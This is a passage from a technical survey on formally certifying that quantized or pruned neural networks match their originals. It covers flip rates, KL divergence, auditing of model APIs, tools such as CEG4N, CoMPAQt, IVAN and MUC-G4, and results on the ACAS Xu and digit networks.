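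The first row of the table shows that the original network's answers on this system differ between runs on 1.31% of questions, so even a perfect copy would fail a test for a flip rate below 1%. The engineer has to make the computation repeatable first or accept a higher threshold.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected published results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a benchmark task, covering models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 pairings, the compressed model's accuracy exactly matched the original's, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, 17% of the 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

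Singh also calculates how many questions it takes to show that accuracy has changed by less than a margin m. With a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a model, and an 80% chance of accepting one whose accuracy is truly unchanged, the number is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²,

where d is the flip rate. For MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, the typical flip rate of 14% and a margin of 2 points give 2,164 questions. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. Passing this test shows similar accuracy and leaves the flip rate as high as before. Singh then examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated a margin in advance, and none came with the individual answers that would let a reader check it.

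Some published flip rates need correcting. *The Illusion of Equivalency* compares four models with their 8-bit to 2-bit versions, and reports that a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B changed 31.8% of its decisions on a science test. That figure is the share of questions that the two versions did not both get right, so it includes those that both got wrong. The paper's accuracies (80.8% and 71.0%, with both right on 68.2%) give a flip rate of 15.4%. Quantization may not have caused all of these flips. Mistral's accuracy fell by almost ten points between the original and the 8-bit version, then stayed level down to 4 bits, which suggests that the original ran in a different test set-up.

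### Differences in the probabilities of words

A language model produces text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can compare probabilities as well as answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to token t. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

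*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured the divergence between 50 popular models and their quantized versions. The median was 0.44 bits per byte of text after 8-bit quantization and 0.49 after 4-bit. Quantization shifted models of the same family in nearly the same direction, so the error it introduces is partly systematic.

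*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out that KL divergence is very sensitive to probabilities near zero, which are common at very low bit widths. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 1%. If the probability under the compressed model falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰, the token's contribution to the divergence quadruples, although the compressed model is unlikely to produce the token in either case.

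The number of changed tokens is easier to interpret. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version compressed to an average of 5.7 bits per weight. Both models received the same preceding text at every step, so an early difference could not cause later ones. Their most probable next tokens differed at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. If such differences occurred independently, about 15% of 100-token answers would contain none. But all the positions came from 15 prompts, so they are far from 6,531 independent trials.

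### Testing which version a service runs

People who use a language model through an online service cannot see whether the provider has quantized it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that needs only the text the service returns. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the models probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantization and other alterations with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from the published model.

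Later work shows that detection depends heavily on the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that benchmark scores barely distinguish quantized models from their originals. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one kind of query detected a switch to a 4-bit model about 42% of the time, while another detected it only 6% of the time, close to the false-alarm rate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test queries and send them to the original model.

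These audits look for a difference, so a service may pass only because it received too few queries to reveal one. To certify equivalence, an auditor must instead assume that the models differ by more than a stated amount and collect enough evidence to reject that assumption.

### Formal proofs at this scale

No formal proof that a quantized large language model stays within a stated distance of its original seems to have been published. The proofs in earlier sections concern far smaller networks, and most rely on ReLU layers, while language models also multiply activations together and apply softmax inside their layers. Testing every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size Llama 3 uses, allows about 10⁵¹¹ different texts of 100 tokens.

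Recent theoretical work proves related but weaker results. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a language model with a simpler machine that is easier to analyse, and gives formal guarantees for a restricted type of architecture. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) proves theorems about the mean squared error of quantizing a model layer by layer, many of them checked by the proof assistant Lean. A bound on mean squared error still permits large errors on individual inputs. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) also has machine-checked proofs, but cautions that these proofs do not verify that a deployed quantizer follows the mathematical model they assume.

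## What to do when the proof fails

A proof can fail because the two networks differ too much somewhere in the region. It can also fail when they are close enough, because the verifier's bounds are too loose or the verifier ran out of time. Each cause calls for a different response.

### Running the reported input through both networks

Many verifiers that cannot prove a claim return an input on which the guarantee seems to fail. The engineer should run both networks on that input, using the device's own arithmetic for f′. The input is a true counterexample if the outputs differ by more than ε or, for a claim about classes, if the networks choose different classes. In that case, the claim is false, and a better verifier won't help. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, and the proof failed because the verifier's bounds include outputs that the networks cannot produce.

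An earlier section described two networks whose outputs differ by 1 − ½|x₁ − x₂|, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The difference never exceeds 1, but VeryDiff's rules give an upper bound of 2 on the full square. VeryDiff therefore fails at first to prove that the difference stays within ε = 1.5, even though this is true, and any counterexample must be spurious.

A spurious counterexample rules out only one input, and a true one may still exist elsewhere. A test of both networks on a few thousand more inputs, especially near the reported one, is worth running before working for hours on tighter bounds. Tools such as NeuroDiff return no input, so for them this test is the only quick check.

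### When the time runs out

A timeout leaves the claim undecided, but the unfinished run may still narrow the range for the maximum difference between the two networks' outputs. That maximum is at least the largest difference observed when running the networks, and at most the smallest upper bound proved so far, which many tools can report. If the claim was ε = 1.5, the largest observed difference is 1.2 and the proved bound is 1.6, the engineer already has a certificate for ε = 1.6 and can decide whether that is good enough.

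A solver that only looks for a violation at a fixed ε gives no such bound when it times out. The engineer can run it again with a larger ε, since a looser bound is usually easier to prove.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Splitting the input ranges can tighten loose bounds. This works well for networks with few inputs, but an image has too many. The verifier can instead split on an unstable neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

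Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure, called branch and bound:

1. The verifier tries to prove the claim. If it succeeds, the work is finished.
2. If it returns an input that is a true counterexample, the claim is false.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, the tool picks an unstable neuron and creates two smaller problems, one for each sign of the neuron's input.
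4. The tool repeats these steps on both problems until it has proved every remaining one or found a true counterexample.

In the example above, one neuron split gives the exact answer, whereas splitting the inputs takes four boxes even for ε = 1.5.

Neuron splitting takes longer when more neurons are unstable, and their number depends heavily on the input region. On two networks with 2,068 ReLU neurons, Fukuda and colleagues found an average of 17 unstable neurons when an eighth of the inputs varied, and 406 when all of them did. Comparing two networks also adds a second set of neurons to split.

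The order of the splits matters too. Trying every candidate would take too long, so tools use numbers they have already calculated to estimate how much each split would tighten the output bound.

### Splitting on the sign of the difference

Fukuda and colleagues propose another kind of split in their tool, SABRE, which checks how far apart one network's outputs can be for two nearby inputs. SABRE does not handle two different networks, and they treat differential verification as a separate problem. But both problems involve pairs of matching neurons, so the method is relevant here.

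SABRE splits on the sign of d, the difference between two paired neurons before the ReLU, and treats d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases. When both neurons are unstable, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d. If d ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, the tilted bounds described earlier leave an uncertainty of 0.4 for every value of d. Knowing the sign reduces the uncertainty to |d|, which is half as large on average. In the paper's small example, splitting on the sign of d bounded the output difference between −0.067 and 0.15, compared with −0.15 and 0.15 when splitting an ordinary neuron.

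SABRE is incomplete because knowing the sign of d does not make either neuron stable. Even after SABRE has fixed every sign, some uncertainty can remain.

The table shows how many of the 817 problems in the experiments the underlying verifier settled without splitting, and how many more each kind of split settled within the time limit. For ordinary neuron splitting, it gives the result from the better of two variants.

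| Networks | Problems | No splitting | Added by splitting on neurons | Added by splitting on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE settled more problems on four of the five sets, though about 60% of all the problems remained open. When it chose which difference to split at random instead of by its own method, the gain fell from 67 to 44 problems on ACAS Xu and from 33 to 9 on traffic signs.

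The photographs are the exception, because SABRE added only 5 problems and ordinary neuron splitting added 16 when the two inputs could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel value. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and ordinary splitting 4. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that their split is less effective when the differences between paired neurons are small. They also found many more unstable neurons in the photograph network, so each split achieved less.

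The same split should work for a compressed network, since the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d for any pair of neurons. The verifier would only need to add the terms for the changed weights and biases. Fukuda and colleagues did not test this. In a lightly compressed network, paired neurons differ only slightly, so ordinary neuron splitting may be the better choice there.

### CEG4N: searching for bit widths that pass

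A true counterexample means that either the network or the guarantee has to change. The obvious change to a quantized network is to add bits, but more bits do not always bring it closer to the original, so every new version needs its own proof. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, automate the search with a loop:

1. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions through random changes and selection, looks for the smallest total number of bits. It chooses a width between 2 and 52 bits for each layer. A candidate qualifies only if it chooses the same class as f on every input in a list, which starts with ordinary samples.
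2. ESBMC, a verifier for programs written in C, checks the candidate for Top-1 equivalence with f on regions around sample inputs.
3. If ESBMC finds a counterexample, CEG4N adds it to the list and returns to step 1.
4. If ESBMC proves every region, CEG4N returns the candidate. If the check fails even with 52 bits in every layer, CEG4N reports failure.

The list saves work because running a network on a few inputs is much faster than verifying it. The two-input example from the first section shows how, using ε-equivalence instead of Top-1 equivalence. Rounding its weights to whole numbers failed for ε = 1.5, with (6, 5) as the counterexample. With one or two fractional bits, the weights 1.9, 2.1, 1.1 and 1.0 still round to 2, 2, 1 and 1, so both candidates fail as soon as they are run on (6, 5). With three fractional bits, the weights become 1.875, 2.125, 1.125 and 1. The difference at (6,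 5) falls to 0.425, which is also the maximum for the whole box, so this candidate passes the verifier.

Matos and colleagues report results for five ACAS Xu networks, two digit classifiers with at most 35 neurons, and three tiny networks that classify flowers or seeds. The ACAS Xu networks needed 5 to 14 bits per layer. The average was 8.4, which saves roughly three quarters of the bits compared with 32-bit weights. The other networks needed 2 to 4 bits per layer.

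Every successful run finished in one iteration. ESBMC never found a counterexample, so the experiments did not test the counterexample feedback that the method is named for. ESBMC timed out on both digit networks when all 784 pixels could vary, and the proofs succeeded only when 5 or 10 pixels could vary. The paper's text mentions four timeouts, but its table shows two.

The certified networks lost accuracy. The flower classifier fell from 93.3% to 83.3%, and the smaller digit classifier from 92.0% to 86.7%. These losses are consistent with the proofs, which cover only the regions around a few samples. With GPFQ, a quantization method that does not guarantee equivalence, the tiny networks lost far more accuracy, but the smaller digit classifier lost only 0.7 points. CEG4N rounds only weights and biases, so its certificates do not cover a device that also rounds activations.

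Other methods quantize a network under a guaranteed error bound. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) cite examples by Lohar and colleagues (2023) and Ben Khalifa and Martel (2024). They note that each guarantee depends on the method's own quantization scheme and that the methods cannot detect or correct a change in the predicted class.

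### CoMPAQt: catching doubtful answers on the device

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, CoMPAQt, allows for f′ sometimes choosing a different class than the original network does, and identifies which answers could be affected. The device keeps the other answers and sends the inputs with doubtful answers to a more precise network.

A network's lead on an input is its top score minus the runner-up's. For each class c, CoMPAQt calculates a bound B_c, the largest lead with which f′ can choose c on an input where f chooses another class. If f′ chooses c with a lead above B_c, f must choose c too. The paper calls the lead "classification confidence", but it involves no softmax.

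The one-input classifier from the section on Top-1 equivalence has scores f = (10h, 5) and f′ = (9h, 5), where h = max(0, x) and x lies between −1 and 1. Whenever f′ chooses class 1, so does f, so B₁ = 0. But f′ can choose class 2 with a lead of almost 0.5 while f chooses class 1, so B₂ = 0.5. The device needs help only when f′ chooses class 2 with a lead of at most 0.5, which happens for x between 0.5 and about 0.556, or 2.8% of the range.

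The device can check this condition because the condition depends only on the scores of f′. The condition in δ-Top-1 equivalence depends on f's confidence, which a device that runs only f′ does not have.

**Computing the bound.** CoMPAQt encodes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program over every possible input, and maximises the lead of f′ where the two networks predict different classes. It lets each rounded value lie anywhere within half a step of the unrounded one, because encoding the rounding exactly would need a 0-or-1 variable for each bit of every activation. This can make B_c larger than necessary, which sends more inputs to the fallback but keeps the guarantee sound.

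The program also includes bounds on the difference between each pair of neurons. Adding them reduced the average bound from 5.54 to 0.23 on one credit-default network with 16-bit numbers. The solver stops after 90 minutes per class and returns the best bound it has proved, so a timeout still gives a usable result.

Two printed constraints need correcting. They keep a rounded activation between the smallest and largest values that the unrounded activation can reach, but rounding can push it outside that range. For example, if the largest value is 1.7 and the step size is 1, the activation can round to 2. An implementation has to allow an extra half step on each side, because otherwise the solver could exclude real inputs and return a bound that is too low.

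**Using the bound.** The device starts with the 8-bit network. Suppose the bounds for the chosen class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network's lead is 2. That lead is below the 8-bit bound, and the 12-bit network's lead would probably be below its bound too, so the device skips to 16 bits. If the 16-bit network's lead exceeds the 16-bit bound for the class it chooses, the device accepts the answer. Otherwise it runs f. If the bounds are correct, the final answer always matches f's.

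### What CoMPAQt saves and what it costs

The main experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and small convolutional networks. These networks predict income from 14 features, predict credit default from 23, or recognize digits. The table gives averages over 12 combinations of network and scaling method, without retraining.

| Bits | Test inputs accepted under the bound | Test inputs on which the networks agree |
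|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.6% | 98.8% |
| 12 | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 99.2% | 99.99% |

The paper's text gives 90.4% for the accepted share at 12 bits, but its table averages 95.4%.

At 8 bits, the device sends almost half of the inputs to a more precise network, although the 8-bit answer is nearly always the same as f's. For the digit networks, it accepts the 8-bit answer for only 7% to 15% of images, so starting with the 12-bit network takes less computation.

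Averaged over several starting precisions, the system reduced computation 3.8-fold compared with always running f. The reduction was 4.3-fold when starting at 8 bits without retraining and 2.2-fold when starting at 16 bits. Running the 8-bit network alone would reduce computation ninefold, but without any guarantee. These figures estimate computation from the bit widths of the numbers being multiplied, not from measured time or energy.

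The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which an input passes through all four networks and takes 1.8 times as much computation as running f alone. This matters if the device has to answer by a fixed deadline. The system saves no memory either, because the device has to keep f. Storing all four versions separately takes 68 bits per weight instead of 32.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tested CoMPAQt on collision avoidance. They used the ACAS Xu networks to train five much smaller ones, each with two hidden layers of 25 neurons, and simulated 10,000 encounters. The aircraft's path differed from its path under the floating-point networks by an average of 4,669 feet with the 16-bit versions alone and 72,104 feet with the 8-bit versions. A single changed advisory alters the aircraft's course and therefore all later inputs to the networks. With CoMPAQt, the paths were identical to those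 under the floating-point networks and took about a sixth of the computation.

CoMPAQt has an ensemble variant for devices that cannot run f. It uses several low-precision networks instead. The engineer trains additional floating-point networks with different random seeds, quantizes them all and computes a bound for each. The device runs the quantized networks one after another until one has a lead above its bound. If none does, the device returns the first network's answer with a warning.

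In tests on one income network and one credit network, this reduced computation 4.1-fold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report 99.994% consistency on test inputs, but that figure appears to count inputs on which at least one network passed its own bound. An answer that passes this check matches the floating-point version of the network that gave it, which may disagree with f. The ensemble therefore does not guarantee Top-1 equivalence with f. It may not save memory either, since four 8-bit networks take as much space as one 32-bit network.

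**Retraining.** Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried quantization-aware training, which takes rounding into account while the network learns. On the seven combinations they tested with and without it, this training raised the average share of inputs accepted at 8 bits from 66.0% to 74.7%. One credit network improved from 75% to 96%, but one income network fell from 64% to 52%. The training also changes the floating-point network, so the engineer has to test or verify that network again, or compare the compressed version with the old f.

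### Choosing a response

For the two-input example, three of the responses below would work. Raising ε from 1.5 to 1.7 makes the claim true without changing the network. Limiting x₁ to at most 5 reduces the largest difference to about 1.45, but halves the input region. Keeping three fractional bits reduces the largest difference to 0.425.

| Response | When it fits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refine the bounds | The counterexample is spurious, or the tool timed out | Computing time, which can grow exponentially with the number of splits |
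| Weaken the guarantee | The application can tolerate a larger ε, a higher δ or a lower γ | The surrounding system has to absorb larger errors or more exceptions |
| Shrink the region | The true counterexamples lie where the device rarely or never operates | No guarantee outside the region, so the device must detect such inputs and handle them another way |
| Add bits | The device has spare memory and computing power | A larger network and a new proof for each width, with no assurance that one more bit helps |
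| Retrain | Training data are available, and extra bits are too expensive | Training time and a new proof, plus new tests of the reference network if it changes too |
| Add a fallback | The device can store a more precise network and tolerate varying response times | Extra memory, and more computation than the original on the hardest inputs |

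## Carrying proven properties from the original to the compressed network

An engineer often wants equivalence because somebody has already proved a useful property of the reference network f, for instance that it never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. To establish the same property for the compressed network f′, the engineer can either combine the old proof with a certificate of ε-equivalence or verify f′ directly, using the old proof to shorten the work.

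### The margin argument

Many useful properties are linear inequalities on the outputs,

c·f(x) ≤ b for every x in X,

where c lists one coefficient for each output, and c·f(x) is the sum of the outputs multiplied by their coefficients. The property holds with margin m if c·f(x) ≤ b − m throughout X. For the compressed network,

c·f′(x) = c·f(x) + c·(f′(x) − f(x)) ≤ (b − m) + ε·Σᵢ |cᵢ|.

The first term is at most b − m because of the margin. The second is at most ε·Σᵢ |cᵢ| because output i moves by at most ε, which changes the sum by at most ε|cᵢ|. So f′ has the property whenever

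ε·Σᵢ |cᵢ| ≤ m.

In the ACAS Xu benchmark networks, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen, so "clear of conflict" is ruled out in a region if its score there always exceeds the score for "strong left". Suppose a verifier has proved this for f with a margin of at least 0.1. The property is the inequality "strong left" minus "clear of conflict" ≤ 0. The absolute values of its coefficients, 1 and −1, add up to 2, so ε ≤ 0.05 suffices, and Teuber and colleagues used 0.05 for these networks. In the worst case, a "clear of conflict" score of 0.30 and a "strong left" score of 0.20 in f both become 0.25 in f′. If the device breaks ties in favour of "clear of conflict", ε must be less than 0.05.

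A proof about f may show only that, at every input in the region, some advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict", and that advisory can differ from input to input. The argument still works if, at every input, at least one advisory scores lower by 0.1 or more, because that advisory cannot score higher than "clear of conflict" in f′.

The property carries over only to inputs that both the old proof and the certificate cover. The certificate must bound every output with a nonzero coefficient, and if the device rounds activations, ε must include that rounding error. If the certificate guarantees coverage γ of the region rather than every input, the property carries over to at least that share.

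If f exceeds b by more than ε·Σᵢ |cᵢ| at some input, f′ also violates the property at that input.

### When the margin is zero or too small

Suppose f gives both "strong left" and "clear of conflict" a score of 0.25 at some input. The property holds there because "strong left" scores no higher than "clear of conflict", but the margin is zero. A network that scores "strong left" at 0.251 and "clear of conflict" at 0.249 is within 0.001 of f at that input and violates the property. A network can violate it in the same way within any positive tolerance ε, so the argument fails however small ε is.

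A verdict of "verified" usually means only that the margin is not negative. To measure the margin, the engineer can replace b with b − m and run the verifier again, or use an optimisation solver to find the largest value of c·f(x) and subtract it from b. An incomplete verifier's upper bound on c·f(x) also gives a valid margin, though often a smaller one than the true one.

Bounding each output separately can waste some of the margin, for instance when compression raises every score by the same amount. Bounding c·(f′(x) − f(x)) directly is more precise. To do this, the engineer appends c to both networks as a final layer and runs a differential verifier on the resulting single output. If the upper bound on the difference is at most m, f′ has the property.

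The sign of the difference also matters. In the two-input example from the first section, f′ − f lies between 0.4 and 1.7 on the whole box, so any lower bound on f also holds for f′, even with zero margin. An upper bound is guaranteed to carry over only if f satisfies it with a margin of at least 1.7. The largest value of f on the box is 1.7, so f satisfies f(x) ≤ 3 with a margin of 1.3, and the argument proves only that f′(x) ≤ 3.4. But f′ never exceeds 3, so a failed transfer is not evidence that f′ lacks the property.

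### From the pruned network back to the original

The difference between two networks is the same whichever one it is measured from, so a proof about the compressed network can also establish a property of the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce the hardware needed for verification. An Ising solver is a specialised machine, often optical or quantum, that searches for the best setting of many two-valued variables called spins. Current machines have few spins, and verifying a pruned network requires fewer of them than verifying the original.

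Their theorem concerns robustness, meaning here that a network gives the correct class for every input in a small ball. Let τ, like ε above, bound how far any output of the pruned network can differ from the original's in that ball. The correct class's lead over its closest rival then differs by at most 2τ between the networks. If the verifier shows that the pruned network's smallest lead in the ball lies between L and U, the original's lies between L − 2τ and U + 2τ.

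The original is therefore robust if L is greater than 2τ, and not robust if U is at most −2τ. For example, if τ is 0.2 and the pruned network always leads by at least 0.5, the original leads by at least 0.1. Counting the test images that meet each condition gives lower and upper limits on the share for which the original is robust.

Li, Liu and colleagues also give a formula for τ:

τ ≤ Σₗ ‖ΔWₗ‖ · Hₗ₋₁ · (the product of ‖W′ⱼ‖ over all later layers j).

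Here ΔWₗ is the change in the weights of layer l, Hₗ₋₁ is the largest activation that can enter that layer in the original network, and ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. Each term multiplies the most error a layer can add by the most that later layers can amplify it.

This bound is quick to calculate but loose. For the rounded weights in the two-input example, it is 0.2 × 6 × 2 = 2.4, while the true maximum is 1.7. The bound also depends on how the engineer records a deletion. If pruning deletes the first neuron and leaves the other weights alone, the output changes by up to 9.3. Setting the neuron's incoming weights to zero gives a bound of 4 × 6 × 2 = 48, but setting its outgoing weight to zero gives 1 × 11.6 = 11.6. In deeper networks the products grow quickly, so a differential verifier will usually find a smaller τ.

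The formula assumes that pruning leaves the biases unchanged, so a retrained network needs an extra term for each layer whose biases have changed. The experiments in the paper's main text don't test the transfer, so it is unclear how often a pruned network's lead exceeds 2τ in practice.

This direction is useful only to someone who needs a guarantee for the original network. If only the pruned network runs on the device, the proof about it is enough.

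### Reusing work from the reference proof

If the margin is too small, the engineer can verify f′ directly. Doing so from scratch would repeat much of the earlier work, because f and f′ behave alike on most inputs. The same problem arises in automated driving, where developers keep fine-tuning their networks and encountering new kinds of input. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* considers how to transfer earlier safety proofs in those cases.

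*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that reuses templates. A template is a region of activation values at an intermediate layer from which the remaining layers always produce the correct class.

1. FANC runs an input through the first layers of f and grows a box around the resulting activations, for as long as the verifier can prove that the later layers classify the whole box correctly.
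2. It compares the activations of f and f′ on that input and widens the box in the few dimensions where f′ seems likely to fall outside it.
3. It checks that the later layers of f′ also classify the whole box correctly.
4. For each input region, it propagates bounds through f′ only as far as the box. If they fit inside, the proof is finished. Otherwise it continues to the output as usual.

Because step 3 checks f′ itself, a large difference between the networks can make FANC slow but cannot make it unsound.

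The savings come from using one template for many proofs. For example, proving that no change to a 2-by-2 patch of pixels can alter a digit's class takes 729 proofs, one for each position of the patch. A template halfway through the network can at best halve the work. If it captures 70% of the input regions, the speedup is about 1.5×, before counting the time to create and check the template.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) shows that naive template reuse can slow verification down. On one digit network, with a verifier that used simple interval bounds, an existing strategy captured only 28.7% of the queries and achieved a speedup of 1.02×. Das and colleagues built a tool that automatically chooses the layers for templates and omits templates that seem unlikely to help. It captured 92.0% of the same queries and achieved a speedup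 of 1.40×.

**Incremental verification.** *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, which saves the tree of splits from a branch-and-bound proof for f. When it verifies f′, it starts from the final cases in that tree and skips the intermediate attempts that failed for f. It also measures how much each split tightened the bounds, removes the least useful splits, and favours the most useful ones if it has to split further.

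In the paper's small example, verifying f′ from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old tree takes five, and removing an unhelpful split from the tree reduces this to three.

IVAN saves the most time on hard problems. It cut the time for one digit problem from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a speedup of 43×, by shrinking the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy problems took slightly longer. Speedups were larger when quantization changed the weights less. On the ACAS Xu networks, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as the ordinary verifier at 16 bits and 3.1 times as fast at 8 bits. Reusing the old tree without removing any splits was less reliable, and for one 8-bit photograph classifier it was slower than starting from scratch.

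The paper proves that the old tree needs no further splits if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough. If the tree proves the property for f with margin m, the limit on the weight change is m/(‖c‖·η), where η bounds the norm of the activations entering the last layer and all norms are Euclidean. With a margin of 0.1 between two scores and η = 10, the limit is about 0.007. The output layer of an ACAS Xu network has 250 weights, so if rounding moves each of them by half a step, the step can be at most about 0.0009. IVAN still works for larger changes, but it may need more splits.

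**Reusing contradictions.** *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) saves the reasons why the verifier ruled out cases instead of the order in which it tried them. In each case, the verifier assumes that certain neurons are active and others inactive. If no input in the region fits these assumptions and violates the property, the assumptions form a contradiction. MUC-G4 then removes the assumptions that the contradiction doesn't need, which leaves a minimal unsatisfiable core. For example, if no violation is possible while the first neuron is inactive, that assumption alone is a core, and it rules out every case that includes it.

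MUC-G4 then checks whether each core still holds with the weights of f′. It rules out every combination that contains a core that still holds, and searches only the rest.

If f violated the property, MUC-G4 starts with the case that contained the old counterexample and works outward from there. Checking the cases most likely to contain a counterexample first can save a lot of time if f′ also violates the property. It helps much less if f′ has the property, because a proof has to settle every case regardless of the order.

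| Tool | What it reuses | Speedup on quantized networks | Speedup on pruned networks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANC | Regions at an intermediate layer | Median 1.55×, up to 4.1× | Median 1.48×, up to 2.8× | DeepZ, an incomplete verifier |
| IVAN | The tree of splits | Geometric mean 2.4× on image networks, 3.8× on ACAS Xu | Not reported | Established branch-and-bound methods |
| MUC-G4 | Minimal unsatisfiable cores | Average 14.1× on ACAS Xu | Average 9.2× on digit networks | Its own solver without reuse |

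These speedups do not show which tool is fastest. MUC-G4 has the largest speedup, but its baseline is a solver that Li and Li built themselves, and a slower baseline makes the speedup larger.

### How much of a proof survives compression

Li and Li also measured what share of the cores from each original proof still held after compression. They quantized all 45 ACAS Xu networks and checked two properties. All the cores still held in 17.4% of the proofs, at least 95% of them held in another 76.8%, and at least 90% held in the rest.

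Pruning preserved much less. Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from eight small digit networks and tested each on four images. Only 47.2% of the proofs kept 80% or more of their cores, and 16.7% kept less than 20%.

Li and Li suggest that quantization largely preserves which neurons are active, whereas pruning disturbs the relationships between neurons. This is plausible, but they quantized one family of networks and pruned another instead of applying both methods to the same networks, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the compression method. The pruning sample is also small, and the published percentages fit 36 proofs better than the 32 the paper describes.

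Li and Li acknowledge that MUC-G4's overall performance "may not be satisfactory". They attribute this largely to the ordinary linear programming solver that checks each case, which they chose so that another verifier's search strategy would not affect the results. They propose replacing it with a faster verifier but did not test this. Reusing the old cores made verification much slower on three of the pruned networks' problems.

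Like SimCert's alignment, MUC-G4's encoding of a pruned network does not allow for retraining. To cover a retrained network, an engineer would have to enter the new weights, as is already done in the encoding for quantized networks, and fewer cores would probably remain valid. IVAN and MUC-G4 model quantization only as a change in the weights, so their proofs don't cover a device that rounds its activations.

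### Choosing between equivalence and proof reuse

A certificate of equivalence requires one calculation for a region and then covers every linear property that holds there with enough margin, including properties proved about f later. It also bounds changes in behaviour that no stated property covers.

It is hard to obtain a small enough ε on a large region. QEBVerif's first stage almost always failed to do so on the regions of published ACAS Xu properties. An exact check may do better, but it can take far longer.

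Proof reuse checks one property at a time, and proving one does not establish the others. But it can work even when the two networks' outputs are not close. A network that doubled every one of f's scores would fail ε-equivalence for any small ε, but it would still never advise "clear of conflict" where f never does. Proof reuse can also establish properties that hold with zero margin, or with too little margin for the transfer to work, such as f′(x) ≤ 3 in the two-input example.

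An engineer with many properties to preserve can start with one certificate, use it for every property with enough margin, and verify the rest directly on f′. This requires saving more than a verdict of "verified" when verifying the reference network. The margin argument needs the size of each margin, and the reuse tools need the templates, the tree or the cores.

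## What has been certified on collision-avoidance and image networks

Most published proofs of ε-equivalence concern the ACAS Xu networks and a few networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. The usual tolerance is ε = 0.05 for ACAS Xu, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and ε = 1 for the digit networks, whose scores typically run from −10 to 10. In both cases, the compressed network's score may differ from the original's by up to 5% of that range.

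### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff on 16-bit copies

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three that recognize digits, and one that recognizes activities such as walking or sitting from 561 smartphone measurements. Each compressed copy had 16-bit weights, the mild rounding mentioned earlier. With a limit of 30 minutes per claim, ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 claims. ReluVal and DeepPoly, applied to a merged version of each network and its compressed copy, proved 413 and 322.

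On ACAS Xu, ReluDiff proved 123 of 142 claims. Its advantage was largest on regions that needed little splitting. For one property, checked on 42 networks, ReluDiff took 47 seconds in total, while ReluVal took over six hours. ReluDiff divided the regions into about 66,000 boxes and ReluVal into more than 66 million.

Paulsen and Wang repeated the test with NeuroDiff and a stricter tolerance. They also ran their upgraded version of ReluDiff on the same computer. In the table, every unfinished claim is counted as taking 30 minutes.

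| Tool | ε | ACAS Xu claims proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded ReluDiff | 0.05 | 141 of 143 | 2.1 hours |
| NeuroDiff | 0.05 | 143 of 143 | 35 minutes |
| Upgraded ReluDiff | 0.01 | 91 of 143 | 26.8 hours |
| NeuroDiff | 0.01 | 138 of 143 | 4.6 hours |

These totals are sums from the paper's tables. By this count, NeuroDiff has 47 more proofs than ReluDiff at ε = 0.01, but the paper's text gives the difference as 53.

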